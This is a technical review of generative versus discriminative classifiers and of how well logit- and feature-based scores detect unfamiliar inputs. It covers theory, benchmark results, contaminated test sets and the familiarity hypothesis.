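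Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 small public datasets, including voting records, sonar signals and handwritten digits, and averaged the results over 1,000 random train/test splits. Most of the curves behaved as predicted. By Xue and Titterington's count, logistic regression never caught up on six of the datasets. Ng and Jordan attributed such cases mainly to datasets too small to show the crossing.

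### Is it generative training or the independence assumption?

A logarithmic requirement is a much larger advantage than the constant factor Efron found. Ng and Jordan partly explain the difference by noting that Efron's discriminant analysis estimates how every pair of features varies together, which takes a number of examples at least proportional to the number of features. The proof of fast learning therefore depends on the independence assumption and does not extend to generative training in general.

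Xue and Titterington's main objection was that naive Bayes assumes independent features and logistic regression does not, so comparing them mixes the effect of the assumption with the effect of the training method. As a fairer comparison, they proposed pairing logistic regression with discriminant analysis that uses a full covariance matrix. When they repeated the 15 experiments with the original pairing, the generative method did better with few examples and the discriminative method did better with many on 11 datasets. They could apply the fairer comparison only to the eight datasets with continuous features, and they saw the same pattern on six of them. Even on those six, the evidence was weaker because the two methods had similar errors on large training sets.

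Xue and Titterington also simulated 16 datasets with two features each. When the data met the assumptions of discriminant analysis, it was the best method at every training size. When the data strongly violated them, logistic regression was generally better, and there was no convincing evidence that discriminant analysis learned faster. These simulations are a weak test of a claim about large n, the number of features, because n and log n hardly differ when n is two. Xue and Titterington concluded that there is no general criterion for choosing between the methods, and that the choice depends on whether one has more confidence in the model of p(y|x) or the model of p(x,y).

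In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to more than two classes and to the logistic loss used in practice. They again found that, with n features, naive Bayes needs on the order of log n training examples to approach its final error, while logistic regression needs on the order of n. They then trained both classifiers on features from seven pretrained vision networks, using two standard sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Naive Bayes approached its final error faster in all 14 combinations, but only eight showed the two regimes, in which naive Bayes is more accurate with few examples and logistic regression is more accurate with many. Six of those eight involved the three networks pretrained on labels or captions. A classifier can therefore approach its final error quickly and still be too inaccurate to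 be useful.

### Where the training signal goes

Deep generative models also tend to classify less accurately, and the independence assumption cannot explain this because they can represent how features depend on each other. Another possible explanation is their training objective. Maximising the likelihood amounts to compressing the data as well as possible, since an ideal code needs −log₂ p(x) bits to store x without loss. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) uses this comparison to explain why strong generative models can classify poorly.

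A colour image of 32×32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If a density model needs about 3 bits for each, the whole image takes about 9,200 bits, while a label from ten equally common classes takes only 3.3 bits. A generative model that ignored the label, and used the same p(x) for every class, would on average need at most 3.3 bits more than a perfect model, or 0.036% of the total. It could make up that loss by using 0.0011 fewer bits for each number, for example by learning the textures of grass and sky. Almost all of the joint likelihood therefore depends on how well the model describes the image, and improving that description need not help it predict the label.

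The label also depends on comparing ten log-likelihoods of around −9,200 bits, which may differ by only a few bits. If the model of one wrong class overestimates the log-likelihood of an image by 0.01 bits per number, the total is 31 bits too high, which multiplies the odds in favour of that class by more than a billion. Cross-entropy penalises this mistake directly, but maximum likelihood does little to prevent it, because the joint likelihood of an image and its correct label does not depend on the image's likelihood under the other classes. In the same way, fitting the model of "fifteen" in speech recognition left the model of "fifty" unchanged.

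Hinton's argument for generative pretraining uses the same arithmetic, but the two arguments are compatible, because modelling images can produce good features even if it is an inefficient way to place the boundary between classes.

### Cost of prediction and training

A discriminative network computes the logits for all classes in one pass. A generative classifier has to compute p(x|y) for each class, which with a large network usually takes at least one pass per class. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a text classifier that puts a class token at the start of the document and runs the network once with each possible token. Two classes take two passes, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would take 1,000. Classifiers made from diffusion models need even more computation. Running the passes in parallel can save time, but it doesn't reduce the total computation.

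Generative networks also take longer to train. Yogatama and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to train a discriminative network on their smallest dataset, which had 115,000 documents, and about two hours to train a good generative one. On the largest, which had 1.4 million documents, the discriminative network took six hours and the generative one took two days. The generative network has to predict each word in a document from a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands, whereas the discriminative network chooses among at most 14 labels.

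Large generative networks need a lot of computation, but not all generative classifiers do. Naive Bayes, for example, trains by counting and predicts by adding log probabilities. Being slow also doesn't make a classifier less accurate. But developers have limited budgets, and with the same budget they can train a larger discriminative network or use more data.

### What the benchmarks leave out

All these comparisons measure closed-set performance, meaning how well a classifier labels test inputs that come from the same source as the training data and belong to the known classes. Accuracy then depends only on which label has the highest p(y|x) for each input, so modeling p(x) helps only if it improves the predicted labels.

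Suppose one classifier labels 95% of familiar inputs correctly and never rejects anything. A second classifier has a detector that rejects 80% of foreign inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and it labels 92% of the familiar inputs it accepts correctly. The first scores higher on an ordinary benchmark, which has no foreign inputs. If 10% of the inputs in actual use are foreign, and rejecting those counts as correct, the first handles 85.5% of all inputs correctly and the second 86.7%. If only 5% are foreign, the first is ahead again, with 90.3% to 87.0%. Whether the classifier with the higher benchmark score is the better choice therefore depends on how often foreign inputs occur and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

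Yogatama and colleagues give an example of what such benchmarks don't measure. They trained a generative network on news articles from three of four topics and found that articles on the missing topic tended to get a lower p(x). In another experiment, they withheld one topic but gave a generative and a discriminative network a numerical representation of its name, derived from how people use the word. The discriminative network never predicted the withheld topic. The generative network at first recognised only about 1% of the articles on it, but most of its few predictions were right, so the researchers could use them as new training examples. After training on them, it recognised 83% of the sports articles when sports was withheld. A discriminative network could learn from the same examples if something else found them. The ordinary test with all four topics measures none of this, and the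 generative network scores 1.5 percentage points lower on it.

### Text classification with few and many labels

Text is a good test of the effect of sample size because researchers can train similar networks in both ways. Yogatama and colleagues used LSTMs, a type of network that reads a document word by word. Their discriminative version predicts the label from its internal state, averaged over the document. The generative version predicts each word from the class and the preceding words, using either one shared network for all classes or a separate network for each. With all the training data, they measured these accuracies:

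| Dataset | Classes | Discriminative | Generative, shared | Generative, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 92.1% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Sogou news | 5 | 94.9% | 90.3% | 93.5% |
| Yelp, star rating | 5 | 59.6% | 52.7% | 51.9% |
| Yelp, positive or negative | 2 | 92.6% | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 98.7% | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Yahoo | 10 | 73.7% | 69.3% | 70.5% |

With only 5, 20, 100 or 1,000 training examples per class, the shared generative network now beat the discriminative one in almost every case on five of the six datasets, all but AG News. This partly answers Xue and Titterington, because these networks do not assume that words are independent. However, the result is experimental, and no proof explains it for networks of this kind.

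Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative? Revisiting Text Classification in the Era of Transformers*, repeated the comparison with transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They used nine datasets, training sets ranging from 128 examples to all available data, and networks of three sizes, for a total of 2,835 training runs. The discriminative model was an encoder, which turns the text into features for a softmax layer. One generative model was autoregressive, predicting the text word by word after the label, and another was a text diffusion model, which learns to restore text from which words have been removed. They also trained a masked language model on hidden words, as in BERT, and had it predict the label by completing the phrase "The label is". The best method depended on both the amount of data and the size of the network:

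| Network size | Few labelled examples | All training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | All methods near chance | Encoder best |
| 6 layers | Diffusion best | Encoder ahead of diffusion |
| 12 layers | Autoregressive and diffusion ahead of encoder | Masked language model best |

The smallest networks show no generative advantage at any sample size. Kasa and colleagues suggest that modelling the text and predicting the label are like two separate tasks, and that a small network lacks the capacity to do both well. This agrees with the argument about bits, since modelling the text would take up most of the network's capacity.

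The success of the masked language model is ambiguous evidence for generative classification. Kasa and colleagues call the model "pseudo-generative" because it never computes p(x|y). It predicts the label from the text in a single pass, as a discriminative classifier does, but unlike the encoder, it has also learned to fill in missing words. Kasa and colleagues compare the benefit of this additional learning to that of unsupervised pretraining.

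The true generative models did best with few labels and at least six layers. Kasa and colleagues recommend them for languages with little labelled text and for systems that need frequent updates from small samples. But they trained every network from random weights and left the effect of pretraining to future work, whereas many developers start from a pretrained model. Their test data also always came from the same distribution as the training data.

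## How classifier confidence behaves on unfamiliar inputs

A discriminative classifier attaches a probability to the label it predicts, but it does not estimate how common the input is. This probability, or confidence, is usually lower on average for unfamiliar inputs, so developers can try to detect them with a simple threshold instead of a second model. But ordinary training does not require confidence to be lower on unfamiliar inputs, and the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs often overlap too much for a threshold to separate them.

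### No output for "none of these"

The softmax divides all the probability among the known classes. Since there is no logit for "none of these", the output can indicate uncertainty only by spreading the probability more evenly. The lowest possible confidence, reached when all the logits are equal, is one divided by the number of classes, or 50% for two classes and 0.1% for a thousand. Cross-entropy training encourages nearly equal logits only for training inputs with ambiguous labels, and it doesn't directly constrain the logits for unfamiliar inputs.

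Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured this confidence in a network they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs from the same classes, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, which has other classes. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes would have given a confidence of 10%. Using low confidence to detect house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.85 but an FPR@95 of 78%.

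### Why one logit outgrows the rest

Hein and colleagues also proved that for a large family of networks, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. The proof covers networks that combine rectifiers (ReLUs) with fully connected, convolutional, residual or pooling layers.

For any particular input, each rectifier is either off, and contributes zero, or on, and passes its input along. As long as this on/off pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants. Each logit is then a linear function of the input plus a constant:

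fₖ(x) = vₖ·x + aₖ

A finite network has finitely many on/off patterns, which divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own vₖ and aₖ. The regions have flat sides and are convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never re-enters it.

Now take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The points αx form a ray that starts at the origin. Because the ray cannot return to a region it has left, and there are only finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one and stay there. In this last region the logits are

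fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ·x) + aₖ,

which are straight lines in α. The line with the steepest slope overtakes all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the confidence tends to 1.

Suppose the three logits in the last region are α, 0.8α + 2 and 0.3α + 1. At α = 1, the second class leads with 72%. At α = 10, the first two classes tie at about 50% each. At α = 50, the first class has 99.97%, and at α = 100 it has more than 99.9999%. Confidence can therefore fall along part of the ray, but it eventually rises again. The argument fails only if two classes tie for the steepest slope. This happens in a negligible share of directions unless two classes have identical vₖ throughout a region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

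Temperature scaling makes the softmax less confident by first dividing all logits by a constant T greater than 1, but confidence still becomes very high when α is large enough. In the example, it reaches 99.9% at α ≈ 45 without scaling and at α ≈ 34,500 with T = 1,000.

Rectifier networks are highly confident far from the training data because of the shape of the functions they compute, not because of the softmax or discriminative training as such. Hein and colleagues compare them with radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every one of these functions is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the confidence approaches its minimum, even though both kinds of network are trained with the same cross-entropy loss.

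The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are limited to a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, and an image therefore cannot move far along such a ray. The theorem gives no distance at which confidence must be high. It also does not apply to an ordinary photograph of an unknown object, whose pixel values are in the same range as those in a photograph of a familiar object.

Hein and colleagues tested whether networks are also overconfident within the limited range of valid pixel values. They multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour images. They then clipped the pixel values back to the valid range, and the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.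 With a factor of 28, clipping sets about 96% of the pixel values to the maximum, so that network was confidently classifying nearly blank white images.

### Four scores from the same logits

Detectors that work on a finished classifier need no retraining, and four of the best known use little more than its logits. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability, which is simply the classifier's confidence, as a baseline. The maximum logit leaves out the softmax and takes the largest fₖ. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum in the softmax's denominator, log Σ exp(fₖ). (Strictly, the energy is the negative of this, but the sign only decides whether high or low values mean "familiar".)

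ODIN divides the logits by a high temperature, often 1,000, before the softmax, and then alters every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. The score is the top probability for the altered image. In the original experiments, the alteration raised the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. When there are many classes, the high temperature also makes the score depend more on how far the top logit exceeds the average of all logits, and less on the next-highest logits.

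Three pairs of logits show the differences:

| Score | Logits (10, 0) | Logits (2, −8) | Logits (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 0.5 |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Energy score | 10.00005 | 2.00005 | 5.69 |
| ODIN at T = 1,000, input unaltered | 0.5025 | 0.5025 | 0.5 |

The first two inputs have the same softmax probabilities because their logits differ by 10 in both cases. Their maximum logits are 10 and 2, so a detector with a threshold of 5 would accept the first and flag the second. The third input would be the strangest by softmax probability, but it has a higher maximum logit than the second. The scores are related by a simple identity:

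log(maximum softmax probability) = maximum logit − energy score

The subtraction cancels any amount common to all the logits, but the maximum logit and the energy score retain it.

Cross-entropy, however, does not constrain the common level of the logits. Subtracting twice the energy score from every logit of a trained classifier, separately for each input, leaves the probabilities, predicted labels and loss unchanged but reverses the sign of the energy score. A detector with an AUROC of 0.89 would then have one of 0.11. Since the loss is the same either way, the usefulness of the common level is a by-product of how networks are built and trained. In practice the level does carry information, because familiar inputs tend to activate the learned features more strongly.

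The common level does not solve the problem of distant inputs either. In the example with three straight lines, the maximum logit at α = 100 is 100, so the input would look more familiar than any ordinary input. The maximum logit would fall along the ray only if the largest slope were negative.

### Near and far foreign images

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 detection methods under common rules. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with an accuracy of 76%. They sorted the foreign images into a near group and a far group. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the near group has photographs of other objects, and the far group has digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet's classes are so varied that no such division by content suggested itself, so there the near group consists of the test sets on which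 detectors did worse. The four scores had these AUROCs:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy score | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |

Using the common level of the logits improves detection by about four points on far ImageNet images and hardly at all on near ones. Many errors remain even on the far images. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists an average FPR@95 on the same three far test sets of 51% for the maximum softmax probability, 44% for ODIN and 38% for the energy score.

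Newer methods mainly improve results on the far group. One of them, ASH, removes the weaker activations and rescales the rest before the network computes its logits. Its AUROC was 0.957 on far ImageNet images but only 0.782 on near ones. On near CIFAR-10 images it scored 0.753, much worse than the plain softmax probability. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best in every test.

These tests count only images from new classes as foreign and only ordinary photographs as familiar. Zhang and colleagues ran a second version in which the familiar images also include blurred photographs, drawings and other covariate-shifted pictures of known classes, which a good detector should accept. The AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points. For the maximum softmax probability, it fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on the near group, so a detector using this score would flag many inputs that a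 robust classifier should handle.

### Do more accurate classifiers detect more?

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) asked whether a classifier needs special methods to reject unknown classes, or only high accuracy on the known ones. They trained networks on some of a dataset's classes, for example six of ten, and tested how well the networks could distinguish the remaining classes from the known ones. Across the standard benchmarks and three training methods, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting unknown ones. For networks of many designs trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were dissimilar. Within the ResNet family alone, it was at least 0.99.

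Vaze and colleagues then improved ordinary classifiers with longer training, more varied image alterations and other standard techniques, and used the maximum logit as the score. This beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. They argue that a network with lower test error should also give more accurate probabilities, so its low confidence is a better sign that an input is unfamiliar. But accurate probabilities on familiar inputs imply nothing about unfamiliar ones, so this explanation makes the correlation plausible without guaranteeing it.

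A later study, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), suggests that the detection of unfamiliar inputs improves with accuracy only up to a point. It tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained, not in their design or data. Among networks no more accurate than the standard version, at 76%, accuracy and detection had a rank correlation of 0.38. Among more accurate networks, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. Some techniques that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, also squeeze the maximum logits into a narrower range, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. Vaze and colleagues had compared networks of different designs and sizes, so part of their correlation may come from the networks' capacity.

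Another part comes from the way the AUROC counts mistakes on familiar inputs. Krumpl and colleagues calculated the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability separately for familiar images that the networks classified correctly (0.907) and those they misclassified (0.677). The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by accuracy. A classifier with 76% accuracy therefore gets 0.85 and one with 90% accuracy gets 0.88, even if the more accurate one is no better at recognising foreign images. Li and colleagues object more generally that doubt about which known label fits an input is a different quantity from whether the input is foreign.

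### Test sets with familiar objects in them

All these figures depend on the assumption that the foreign test images show no objects from the known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet and found such objects in many of them, including 59.5% of those from Places, a set of scenes, and 57.0% of those from Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi. Places had a class called "hayfield", for instance, although "hay" is an ImageNet class. Other images had labels outside ImageNet's classes but showed a known object in the background. According to *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), one photograph in Places also appears in ImageNet's validation set, differing only slightly because of image encoding.

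Test images that are labelled unfamiliar but also contain a known object can lower the scores of good detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a photograph of a flying fox, an unknown class, with oranges, a known class, in the background. A strong network classified the oranges with high confidence, so the benchmark recorded an error. A weaker network classified the image as "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a correct detection of an unfamiliar image. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors were images that contained a known object.

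The problem also affects OpenOOD. Half of its near group for ImageNet is SSB-hard, a set from Vaze and colleagues in which 41.6% of the images show known objects. A perfect detector would accept those images. If their scores were distributed like those of other familiar images, its AUROC would be 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5, or about 0.79. The other half is NINCO, whose 5,879 images Bitterwolf and colleagues checked one by one. A perfect result there would bring the average to about 0.90, so the maximum softmax probability's score of 0.76 is closer to the attainable maximum than it seems. Contamination probably does not explain the correlation that Vaze and colleagues found on ImageNet, because it penalizes the more accurate networks.

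Test sets can also make detection look too easy. If the unfamiliar photographs come from a different source, they may differ from the familiar ones in style or framing, and a detector can respond to those differences instead of the unknown object. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, reduced this problem by choosing 31,807 images of 637 new classes from the larger collection that ImageNet comes from, and removed ambiguous classes by hand. They tested nine detectors on 13 network designs and found that the newer ones were hardly better than the maximum softmax probability at detecting new classes. The newer detectors were also more sensitive to changes of style than to new classes. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the predicted label, but two of the newer detectors then ranked the image as much stranger.

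With cleaner tests and stronger networks, detection now looks better in some cases and worse in others. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) evaluated 21 detectors on a network with 91.5% accuracy. The best detector for each test set had an FPR@95 of 17% on NINCO and 19% on ImageNet-OOD. Most of the leading detectors use the network's features as well as the logits, for example by measuring the distance from the average features of each class.

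Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a harder test from ImageNet's labelling errors. Annotators had re-examined its 50,000 validation images and found no known class for 2,597 of them. A closer check confirmed that 655 of these belonged to none of the known classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". On these 655 images, the same network's best detector had an FPR@95 of 65%. They are an extreme case, since people had mistaken each of them for a known class, but they come from the same source as the familiar images, so differences in style are little help in detecting them.

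The best result on this set came from adding the names of other objects to the softmax. Vision-language models allow this without retraining because they classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model list about 19,600 objects that resemble the known classes, and treated an image as foreign if too much of the probability went to those names. This lowered the best model's FPR@95 from 72% to 51%. When they supplied the correct names of the foreign objects instead, it fell to 6%. The model's features could thus separate most of these images from the known classes, but only with a list of the foreign objects that might appear.

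## Which features a classifier learns and which it ignores

Rozumnyi and colleagues' test with object names showed that a network's features can contain the information needed to recognise foreign objects even when detectors fail to use it. Other networks' features lack this information, because training on labels rewards only features that help to tell the known classes apart. A better score can help only when the features contain the information.

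### What the loss rewards

Suppose a network learns to separate cats from dogs, and one of its hidden units happens to respond to wings. The gradient of the cross-entropy for the weight that connects a feature z to class k is

(pₖ − tₖ) z,

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and tₖ is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. No cat or dog has wings, so z is zero for every training image and the loss never changes the weight. A feature that is equally strong in all training images, such as "this is an animal", only adds a constant to each logit, which the network's bias terms can do as well. Features for muzzles and ears, by contrast, get useful corrections from almost every image. An airplane then reaches the last layer mainly as a pattern of responses from muzzle and ear features. If its nose happens to activate the muzzle feature strongly, the network may predict "dog"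 with high confidence.

Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The network confidently classified the dogs as trucks. Its confidence was so similar for dogs and real trucks that no confidence threshold could separate them.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) proved in *Domain Feature Collapse* that, under an idealized assumption about training, a classifier trained on images from a single domain, such as microscope images of colon tissue, learns a representation that contains no information about the domain. They assume that training finds the representation that retains as little information about the input as possible while still predicting the label. The domain is the same for every training image, so it does not help predict the label and is discarded. Real training does not compress the input that far, but the effect is visible in practice.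 In their experiment with a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on colon tissue, softmax confidence had an FPR@95 of 38% on handwritten digits and 96% on texture photographs. A score based on distances between the same network's features had 28% and 13%. The features had thus retained some information about the domain that the softmax confidence did not reflect.

A follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), measured this loss by the effective rank of the features, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but on six of eight single-domain datasets their effective rank was close to the number of classes. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of household waste, where images within a class differ so much that the network needs more features to recognise them. Even DINOv2, a vision network pretrained without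 labels on very varied images, lost effective rank during fine-tuning on a single domain, and its FPR@95 tended to rise.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Older methods of novelty detection avoided part of this problem because people chose the features. In Fisher's iris data, one species has much shorter petals than the other two. A model fitted only to those two would identify flowers of the third as outliers, because petal length is among the measurements. In a deep network, the training classes also determine which features the network learns.

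In 2022 Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, that a detector using the maximum logit succeeds mainly because unfamiliar images lack familiar features, not because the network detects new ones. The logit for class k is a weighted sum of the features, Σ wⱼₖ zⱼ, plus a constant. An unfamiliar object tends to activate fewer of the features with positive weights, so even the largest logit is low.

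Their simplest evidence is a count of active features. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes produced activations above 1 in about ten features on average, compared with only about six for images of the other four classes.

A second experiment tested whether the missing activity comes from the object or from the background. Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with the objects outlined. They trained a network on eight classes, including birds, boats and dogs, and treated seven others, including cats and buses, as unfamiliar. In each photograph of a familiar class, they blurred the object, left the background sharp, and recorded how every feature changed. A feature that weakens when the object is blurred responds to something on the object, while one that strengthens responds to the absence of something.

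Sorting the features this way helps explain why foreign images have low logits. In the foreign image with the lowest maximum logit, features that respond to something on the object and have positive weights made the logit 6.2 lower than the average for the predicted class. Features that respond to an absence and have negative weights lowered it by another 1.1, and all other features together lowered it by less than 0.2. Across all 857 foreign images, the first group accounted for nearly all the variation in the maximum logit. The blurring left the objects' outlines visible, so the experiment may have missed features that respond mainly to shape.

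Dietterich and Guyer compare these networks to kittens in a 1970 experiment. Kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal stripes later ignored a rod in the other orientation.

### Three predictions

The first prediction was that the maximum logit would detect foreign images better than the Mahalanobis distance, a popular score computed from the features. To use this distance, one fits a normal distribution to the features of each class, with a mean μₖ for each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all of them, as in discriminant analysis. The strangeness of an input with features z is its squared distance to the nearest class:

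minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

If two features vary independently with variances of 9 and 0.25, a deviation of 6 in the first adds 36/9 = 4 to the squared distance, and a deviation of only 2 in the second adds 4/0.25 = 16. The weight of a feature therefore depends on how much it varies and is the same for every class. The maximum logit instead uses weights that the network has learned for each class separately. Dietterich and Guyer measured these AUROCs:

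| Familiar classes | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 classes | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNet, easier foreign classes | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder foreign classes | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

The prediction held, but later work makes this result weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the table suggests. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) showed that the distance depends heavily on the length of the feature vector, so it misses foreign images with short vectors. Dividing every vector by its length before computing the distance consistently improved detection across network designs and foreign datasets. Even without this change, the distance can outperform the logits. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, its FPR@95 for images from other domains averaged 16% over ten single-domain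 datasets, compared with 39% for the maximum softmax probability.

The second prediction was that hiding a familiar object would make it look foreign. Dietterich and Guyer compared foreign photographs from PASCAL VOC with familiar ones, first with the familiar objects visible and then with those objects blurred. The AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540, close to guessing. Blurring an entire object is extreme, so partial occlusion would probably do less harm.

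The third prediction is that training on additional labelled classes improves detection by producing more specific features. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten classes of CIFAR-100 as familiar and ten as foreign, and used the remaining 80 as auxiliary classes. A network trained on only the familiar classes had an AUROC of 0.757. Adding the auxiliary classes to the training raised this to 0.886, although the score used only the logits of the familiar classes. Foreign images still activated fewer features than familiar ones, as the hypothesis implies. The gain may be smaller in practice, because CIFAR-100 consists of groups of related classes, so the auxiliary classes probably included close relatives of the foreign ones.

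*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) varied how familiar the foreign images looked. Cropped foreign photographs were easier to detect than resized ones, which kept their overall structure. This also agrees with the hypothesis.

### Hidden cats and overlooked airplanes

A small example shows the two kinds of error that follow from scoring familiarity by the maximum logit. Suppose the logit for "cat" depends on whiskers, pointed ears and fur, each with a weight of 2 and an activation of 2 when visible. The detector flags an image as unfamiliar if its maximum logit is below 6.

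| Photograph | Logit for "cat" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 12 | Accepted |
| Cat with its head behind a sofa | 4 | Flagged |
| Airplane whose tail fin weakly activates the ear feature | 1 | Flagged |
| Cat next to a toy airplane | 12 or 13 | Accepted |

The detector raises a false alarm for the half-hidden cat and misses the toy airplane. Real networks usually average their features over the whole image, so a second object can weaken the response to the first. But the sum has no term that counts the airplane itself as evidence that the image is unusual.

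The photograph of a flying fox in front of oranges, described by Bitterwolf and colleagues, is a real example of how a familiar object can make a foreign one hard to detect. *Building One-class Detector for Anything* (2023) tested this problem on ImageNet photographs that contain several objects. Scores computed once for the whole image did about as well as chance, with an AUROC of around 0.5, at distinguishing mixed photographs from those with only familiar or only foreign objects.

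Dietterich and Guyer recommend finding the objects in an image and then scoring each one separately. This works only if the object detector also finds objects of unknown kinds. *Redefining Normal* (2024) takes an object-level approach and reports improving on earlier methods by 9% on PASCAL VOC and 18% on COCO, another collection of everyday scenes. But in its test, a photograph is normal if it contains any normal object, so the results do not show whether the method would detect an airplane beside a cat.

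### How much better could a detector be?

Li and colleagues distinguished between errors caused by features that lack the necessary information and errors caused by a poor score. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate familiar from foreign images using the features of four networks trained on ImageNet. They then tested the oracle on new images from the same two sources. Ordinary detectors are trained without foreign examples, so the oracle's AUROC serves as an estimate of the best that any score based on these features could achieve. Even the oracle made many errors on difficult foreign datasets such as ImageNet-OOD.

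In an extreme case of missing information, a network learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with an accuracy of about 95% and was then tested with dogs as the foreign class. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. Dogs are an unusually hard test for this network because they resemble one of its classes. But the pictures contain enough information to tell dogs from cats, and the training task did not require the network to extract it.

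The second source of error is features that vary for reasons unrelated to whether an image is foreign. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 combined directions, choosing the number that worked best for a particular foreign dataset. This improved the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, and nearly closed the gap to the oracle for the two vision transformers in the experiment. However, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals. A developer therefore cannot choose the right directions without knowing what foreign inputs to expect.

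Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with other signals. In 19 settings with images, documents and other text, he measured how a network's features change when parts of it are switched off. A linear classifier trained with foreign examples had AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector that lacked such examples closed the gap. When the foreign class was a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the linear classifier reached 0.88, while the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

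Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, but their test covers only linear classifiers on last-layer features. A nonlinear classifier might find more, and so might a detector that uses earlier layers or the image itself. *MOOD* (2026) tested the first possibility on networks that predict properties of materials. Linear and nonlinear classifiers trained on foreign examples gave nearly the same results, and in the three tasks where the features were the main problem, the nonlinear ones never scored above 0.63. Li and colleagues also trained a new oracle for each foreign dataset, an advantage no deployed detector can have, so the oracle's score is better read as a ceiling than as a realistic target.

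### Ambiguous photographs and confident mistakes

When familiar and unfamiliar inputs have overlapping features, their logit-based scores overlap too. A familiar input can also score as unfamiliar because its label is uncertain. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. A classifier should be unsure which label to give such a photograph, even though the photograph is entirely familiar. When Li and colleagues tested how well logit-based scores separate these photographs alone from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROCs were only about 0.6.

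The opposite error occurs when a foreign image fits one known class well. The networks were about as confident on photographs of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as on familiar images. Across 14 networks and three foreign datasets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the other logit-based scores also averaged over 60%. Adding a feature-based score to a logit-based one helped with textures but did not consistently help on the other two datasets.

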